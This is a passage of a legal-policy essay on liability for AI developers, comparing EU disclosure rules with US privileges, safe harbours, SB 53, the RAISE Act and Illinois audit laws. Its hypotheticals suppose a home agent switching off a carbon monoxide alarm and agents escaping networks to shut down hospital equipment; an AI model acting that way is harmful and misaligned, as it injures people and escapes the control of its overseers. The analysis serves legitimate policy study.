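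The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI could help a claimant find out who received a warning. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must allocate responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks, and describe the allocation in their safety frameworks. In California, where punitive damages depend on the conduct of senior people, a framework could show which executive was supposed to act on an evaluator's finding.

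Claimants in both Europe and the United States could use documents that the Act requires. European officials must not disclose the confidential information they receive, but that duty does not protect the developer's own copy from an American discovery demand. CMS acknowledges that companies might be reluctant to keep red-team records that claimants could request, but points out that companies covered by the Act have to keep them anyway. Lawyers can still influence how a company words its findings and whether it does more than the minimum.

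These compulsory tests may also miss the hazard that injures someone. The code concentrates on a few large-scale dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over models, and harmful manipulation. So a model could pass every required test and still give dangerous medical advice, for example.

For the same reason, it is uncertain whether failing to test would trigger the presumption that a product is defective. The claimant would have to persuade the court that Article 55 is a product safety requirement and that it is meant to prevent the kind of injury the claimant suffered. That argument is plausible if an agent escapes and shuts down a hospital's equipment, but much weaker if a home assistant gives one family bad advice.

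### Example of a claim in Germany

Suppose an American developer releases an AI agent in Germany in January 2027 to manage people's heating, lights and alarms. Two months earlier, an outside evaluator red-teamed it in 150 simulated homes. In 12 of them, the agent switched off the carbon monoxide alarm after a resident complained about noise. The evaluator emailed its report to the developer, which released the agent unchanged. In March, a woman in Leipzig asks the agent to stop the beeping at night. Her boiler leaks carbon monoxide, no alarm sounds, and she suffers lasting brain damage.

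She sues the developer in Leipzig. The alarm's log shows that the agent turned it off, and her medical records confirm carbon monoxide poisoning. This evidence should make her claim plausible enough for the court to order disclosure. The developer's safety document names the evaluator, so she can ask for the evaluator's report on how the agent handled household alarms. The developer objects that the report contains trade secrets. The judge might let the developer redact the description of its safeguards but require it to disclose the 12 failures and the circumstances of each.

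If the developer discloses the report, the claimant has strong evidence that the agent was defective. The report also defeats any claim that nobody could have discovered the problem, even if no employee opened the email. If the developer refuses to disclose it, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The court should then also presume that the defect caused her injury, since poisoning is a typical result of disabling such an alarm. The developer cannot reduce what it owes her by blaming the boiler's manufacturer, but it could argue that she was careless.

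She might win without the report, because the log alone may prove an obvious malfunction. The report would matter more if the log were missing or the developer claimed that she had turned off the alarm.

An American court would give her access to more evidence but also make more of it necessary for some claims.

| | Leipzig, under the directive | United States |
|---|---|---|
| When she can demand the report | During the lawsuit, once her claim is plausible | During discovery, usually after the claim survives a motion to dismiss |
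| Who must produce it | The developer; national law governs requests to the evaluator | The developer and, if she serves a subpoena, the evaluator |
| What else she can seek | Other evidence that is necessary and proportionate | Drafts, internal messages and sworn testimony, within the limits of relevance and proportionality |
| What happens if the developer withholds it | The court presumes a defect | The judge can penalise the developer, in serious cases by ruling against it |
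| What the report helps to prove | The defect, and that somebody could discover it | The defect, notice, carelessness and actual knowledge |
| What she can win | Compensation | Compensation and possibly punitive damages |

The largest difference is in how much the developer's internal messages matter. Suppose the head of product read the report and replied that fixing the alarm problem would delay the launch. That message could support a large punitive award in California, but in Leipzig it would add little to her claim under the directive, because the developer owes the same compensation whether its managers ignored the warning or never saw it.

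She may be able to use American procedure without suing in the United States. A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1782, lets a party to a foreign lawsuit ask a US district court to order someone in its district to produce documents or testify. The Supreme Court ruled in *Intel v. Advanced Micro Devices* (2004) that the evidence need not be obtainable under the foreign court's own rules. If the evaluator were based in California, she could ask a federal judge there to order it to produce its copy of the report and the records of the 150 tests. The judge would have discretion to refuse, and the evaluator could object to the burden, but she would not depend entirely on the developer for the evidence.

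## Laws and proposals that protect test findings or penalise failure to test

In the Leipzig example, the court presumes the agent was defective if the developer withholds the evaluator's report. American lawmakers have tried other ways to influence what companies test and record. Some laws keep safety findings out of court, some bills would shield developers that meet certain conditions, and several new state laws require developers to publish or check more of their safety work.

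To compare these approaches, suppose two developers each release an AI agent that can escape from a customer's network. One had hired an outside evaluator, received a written report describing the escape route, and released the agent anyway. The other never tested for escapes. Each agent later breaks into several American hospitals and shuts down equipment, seriously injuring 120 patients. Under current law, the patients could more easily win against the developer that ignored the report, and could seek punitive damages from it.

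### Safety findings that claimants cannot use

Most courts have refused to create a general privilege for self-criticism, but health care has its own by statute. In 1999, the Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals, and argued that fear of lawsuits discouraged staff from reporting mistakes. Congress created the privilege in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which lets hospitals send reports and analyses of errors to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that studies them and advises on prevention.

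A claimant cannot obtain this material through discovery, a subpoena or a freedom-of-information request, or use it as evidence in a federal or state lawsuit. The privilege applies even if the hospital has not involved a lawyer and does not expect a lawsuit, and it usually survives disclosure of the document. A judge can release the material for a criminal trial after privately finding that it contains important evidence of a crime and that this evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere. There is no similar exception for a patient who claims that the hospital knowingly ignored a danger.

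Patients can still get their medical records and anything else the hospital keeps separately from its reports to the organisation. Kentucky's Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that a hospital could not use the Act to withhold an incident report that state rules required, and Florida's Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2017.

It is uncertain how much the privilege increased reporting. The federal health department's inspector general found that hospitals' reporting systems captured about 14% of the harmful events that Medicare patients suffered in October 2008, shortly before the new arrangements were fully in place. A second review put the share at about half in October 2018. But the two reviews may not be fully comparable, and better electronic records or other safety programmes could explain much of the increase.

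The inspector general also reported in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Of these, 80% said the organisation's feedback had helped prevent harm. But another federal law had given larger hospitals a separate reason to join, and the hospitals were judging their own programmes.

The bar on federal crash investigators' reports is narrower. Nobody may use any part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report "in a civil action for damages resulting from a matter mentioned in the report." The Board's regulations apply this bar to the report that contains its conclusions, such as the probable cause of a crash. Claimants can use the investigators' separate factual reports. They can also question investigators, usually in a deposition before trial, about what they observed but not about their opinions.

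Unlike the hearsay rule, this statute makes no exception for a claimant who wants to use a report only to show notice. Its wording may still allow that use when the report is about an earlier accident. The Board's 2017 findings about Tesla's Autopilot concerned a 2016 crash, so the plaintiffs suing over the 2019 crash in Key Largo could argue that their losses did not result from a matter in that report.

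The bar's main purpose is to keep the Board out of disputes over blame, and the Board can subpoena evidence from companies that will not cooperate. No study appears to have measured whether the bar makes companies more candid.

A privilege for AI evaluations modelled on the patient-safety law would help the developer that ignored its evaluator. The injured patients could not use the evaluator's report, so they would struggle to prove that the developer had the actual knowledge needed for punitive damages. They would also be worse off than most victims of medical errors, who have a medical record, because the report may be the only detailed account of how the agent behaved before release. A rule like the one for crash reports would hurt the patients' case less, because they could use the evaluator's factual record of the escapes even if they could not use its conclusions.

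Neither rule would penalise a developer for failing to test. A privilege might encourage testing by making bad results less damaging in court, but the developer would still have to pay for the test and any repair. As in the earlier incentive example, hiding the results could also reduce a developer's financial reason to make an expensive repair.

Congress could remove the privilege when a developer knowingly ignores a serious hazard. That would give the patients their evidence back but would revive some of the developer's fear of testing, because it could not be sure in advance which findings a court would say it had ignored.

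A patient-safety privilege for AI could also stop an evaluator such as METR from publishing its findings about a named model, if it copied the health-care law's limits on disclosure. That law penalises people who knowingly or recklessly disclose protected material that identifies a patient, hospital or member of staff. Hospitals can still share lessons anonymously because there are thousands of them. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so readers could often guess which one an anonymous report described.

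### Shields for developers that meet conditions

Lawmakers have also considered safe harbours, which protect a developer from some liability if it meets stated conditions. California's SB 813 began as a safe harbour but lost that protection before it became law. The federal RISE Act would protect developers whose tools are used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. Illinois's SB 3444 would protect developers from liability for certain disasters.

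| Measure | What the developer must do | Claims it would block | Conduct it would not protect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 version | Get the model certified by an approved private body | Personal injury and property damage | Intentional misconduct | Replaced by later versions |
| SB 813, final version | Nothing, because audits are voluntary | None | Not applicable | Signed on 9 September 2026 |
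| RISE Act | Publish a model's specification and a description of its performance and limits, and tell professionals about its known failures | Claims over the tool's errors when a professional uses it to serve a client | Recklessness, wilful misconduct and fraud | Introduced in June 2025; not law |
| SB 3444 | Publish and follow a safety protocol, and publish a summary of test results | All liability for "critical harms" | Intentionally or recklessly causing the harm | Sent back to the Senate's Assignments committee in May 2026 |

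Under the original SB 813, California's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that anyone sued over a certified model, including a company that had only deployed it, could have used the certificate as a defence, even if they had acted recklessly. The committee gave the example of a company that noticed serious safety problems with a certified self-driving system but put its cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer.

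The committee thought the bill would discourage companies from examining certified models, because they would lose protection only if somebody could prove intentional misconduct. Certifiers competing for customers might also lower their standards. The bill's sponsor, an organisation named Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

Academics and civil society experts who supported the bill argued that government agencies could not keep up with AI, and that the bill would give developers a reason to meet demanding standards. Consumer lawyers replied that courts could already consider compliance with good standards without blocking injured people's claims. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill for other reasons, including vague terms such as "heightened care" and the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies.

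In April 2025, the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. Contrary evidence could have overcome it. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators later removed the presumption too.

The final law is much closer to what the consumer lawyers wanted. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that someone has audited a model under an official standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A state agency has until 2028 to set criteria for approving independent verifiers. A verifier may charge the developer a market rate, but not one that depends on the result. The agency must also consider inadequate documentation when deciding whether to suspend a verifier. This gives verifiers a reason to resist the kind of advice breach lawyers gave investigators,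 which was to avoid written reports.

The RISE Act relies on professionals to check an AI tool's output. Senator Cynthia Lummis, who introduced it, argued that doctors, lawyers and other professionals should remain responsible for their advice, but need developers to tell them how their tools work. The bill would give a developer 30 days to update its documentation after discovering a new type of failure, but would not require an outside evaluation. A patient harmed by a badly designed medical tool might be able to sue only the doctor, and that claim could fail if the doctor had used the tool carefully.

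SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would cover much larger harms. It defines a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI that, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations or at a computing cost of more than $100 million.

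The bill could therefore leave a developer better off as the number of victims grew. If its escaped agent seriously injured 99 patients and caused less than $1 billion in property damage, ordinary liability would apply, but if it injured 100, the developer might owe nothing. A supporter could answer that a disaster this large might bankrupt the developer anyway, and that the shield would at least give it a reason to publish and follow a safety protocol. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reports that OpenAI backed the bill and that critics considered it unusually permissive.

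Under the bill, a developer would have to say only "whether and how" it would use outsiders to assess risk, so it could qualify without hiring any. It could also qualify without a new protocol or report if it did not reasonably foresee that its model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated. Developers that had a similar protocol could meet the conditions by agreeing to follow the EU's code of practice, or by giving a federal agency access to test their models. The federal agreement would have to let the government release information about evaluations of publicly released models, but the bill would not require the government to release it.

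The bill also treats a developer that chooses one of these alternatives as having complied with the whole subsection that sets the shield's conditions. The same subsection excludes reckless conduct from the shield, so a developer could argue that signing an agreement protected it even if it had been reckless. A court might well reject that reading, but the bill should have ruled it out.

In the hospital example, the developer that ignored its evaluator's report might have escaped liability under the original SB 813 if its agent had been certified, because releasing a product despite a known danger does not necessarily mean intending to hurt someone. SB 3444 would probably deny that developer protection, but only if the patients could prove recklessness. The evaluator's report would therefore be even more valuable to them than in an ordinary negligence case, where proving carelessness is enough.

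The developer that never looked would have needed some kind of audit to obtain a certificate under SB 813, though the auditor might have missed the escape route. Under SB 3444, a developer that ran no tests would ordinarily not qualify for protection, because it would have no results to publish. But if the developer had tested whether its model could help make weapons, and had not thought to test for escapes, it might qualify unless the patients could show that escapes were reasonably foreseeable. Because SB 3444 would protect negligent developers but not reckless ones, it would give developers more reason to avoid learning about specific dangers.

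The RISE Act would not help either developer, because the agents did not injure the patients through errors in a professional's work. Where the Act did apply, a developer would have to disclose the failures it knew about, so a developer that tested less would have less to disclose.

### Laws that require disclosure or audits

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not shield developers from ordinary lawsuits. Both apply mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) with the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

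| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Outside evaluators | Developers must describe their approach to using them and disclose the extent of their involvement | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Usually 15 days | Usually 72 hours |
| Exempt from public-records requests | Incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use, and protected reports by employees | Incident reports and assessments of risk from internal use |
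| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| Who can seek the penalty | Only the attorney general | The attorney general |

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires a developer to hire an outside evaluator. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). New York's legislators also dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

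The public-records exemptions are much weaker than the patient-safety privilege. They stop journalists and others from getting certain documents from the state, but they don't bar a claimant from demanding the developer's copies in discovery. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the unredacted information for five years, so it should still exist if someone sues within that time.

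Both laws preserve existing legal remedies. The injured patients could not sue to collect the state's penalties, but in a negligence suit they could argue that a developer's failure to follow its own published framework was careless. The RAISE Act states that it creates no private right to sue over violations. A developer might use that provision to challenge a claim based on a violation alone, so the patients should also explain why the developer's conduct was unreasonable apart from the violation.

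SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing serious risks if they report certain dangers to the authorities. Outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, are generally not employees of the developer, so this protection may not cover them. The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

Under either law, the developer that ignored its evaluator would have to summarise its assessment of any catastrophic risk and disclose the evaluator's involvement, so the patients would know which evaluator's records to request. The developer could redact the details of the escape route for security reasons. If it claimed without a reasonable basis that the risk was low, it could face a penalty for misleading the public. But neither law would forbid the developer from releasing the agent with a known hazard.

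The developer that never tested for escapes would be breaking the law if its framework promised those tests. If the framework described a narrower set of tests, the developer might comply. California's maximum penalty for a single violation could also be less than the cost of a thorough testing programme. Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, so they would do little to make a developer test for harm to one family or one warehouse.

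The reporting rules have similar gaps, which is why OpenAI did not have to tell California about the attack on Hugging Face. When KQED covered the attack in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. The others may have had none, not noticed any, or decided not to mention them. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said he still thought the law was strong but that the work was not finished.

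### Compulsory independent audits

On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of leading AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, and OpenAI also supported the liability shield proposed in SB 3444.

The audits begin on 1 January 2028 for companies that already qualify. WSGR Data Advisor reports that auditors must receive all material reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. According to the California Assembly committee's description, an auditor must report and explain any material departures from the law's requirements and, where appropriate, recommend improvements. State officials can read the full report, and the developer must publish a summary. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier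 AI transparency and audit requirements* reports that the bill gave private individuals no right to sue over violations.

These audits check whether the developer followed its framework and the law, rather than directly testing whether its model is safe. They would catch the developer that never tested for escapes if it had promised to do so, but might not otherwise. The developer that ignored its evaluator's report would have to explain any departure from its own rules for releasing models. Either way, there would be a written record that the patients could try to obtain.

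The California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups have argued that AI auditing has too few established standards and resources. They want auditors to protect confidential information and to face professional consequences for misconduct. The concern is reasonable because an audit by someone who does not know what to look for could make a careless developer appear careful.

Anthropic has proposed requiring tests as well as compliance audits. In June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for qualified outsiders to test powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the others. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would let evaluators publish their criticisms, subject to limits on confidential information. The same month, two members of Congress released a discussion draft of a federal law that would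 require licensed organisations to check leading developers twice a year.

### Making it more expensive not to test

Courts could also make it easier to sue a developer that did not test. Under Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction rule, the patients could get their case to a jury by showing that the agent had behaved much as a criminal would. They would not need expert evidence of what the developer should have done, so the developer would gain less from having no test results.

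A legislature could go further and allow extra damages against a developer that used no independent evaluator, or make its directors personally liable. Developers would then have to weigh the cost of hiring an evaluator against the risk of a larger award, and their directors would have a personal reason to ask who had tested the model.

Such a law would need to define an adequate evaluation. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the extra damages by hiring a friendly evaluator for a week and denying it the access needed to find an escape route. Even with that definition, the patients might be unable to prove that the agent caused their injuries, and insurance could weaken the law's effect on directors.

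The developer that hired an evaluator and ignored the report would not owe extra damages for failing to hire one. The patients would have to rely on ordinary punitive damages instead, so they would still need access to the report. If lawmakers combined these extra damages with a privilege like the one for patient safety, the developer could avoid the damages by commissioning the report, then use the privilege to keep it from the jury.
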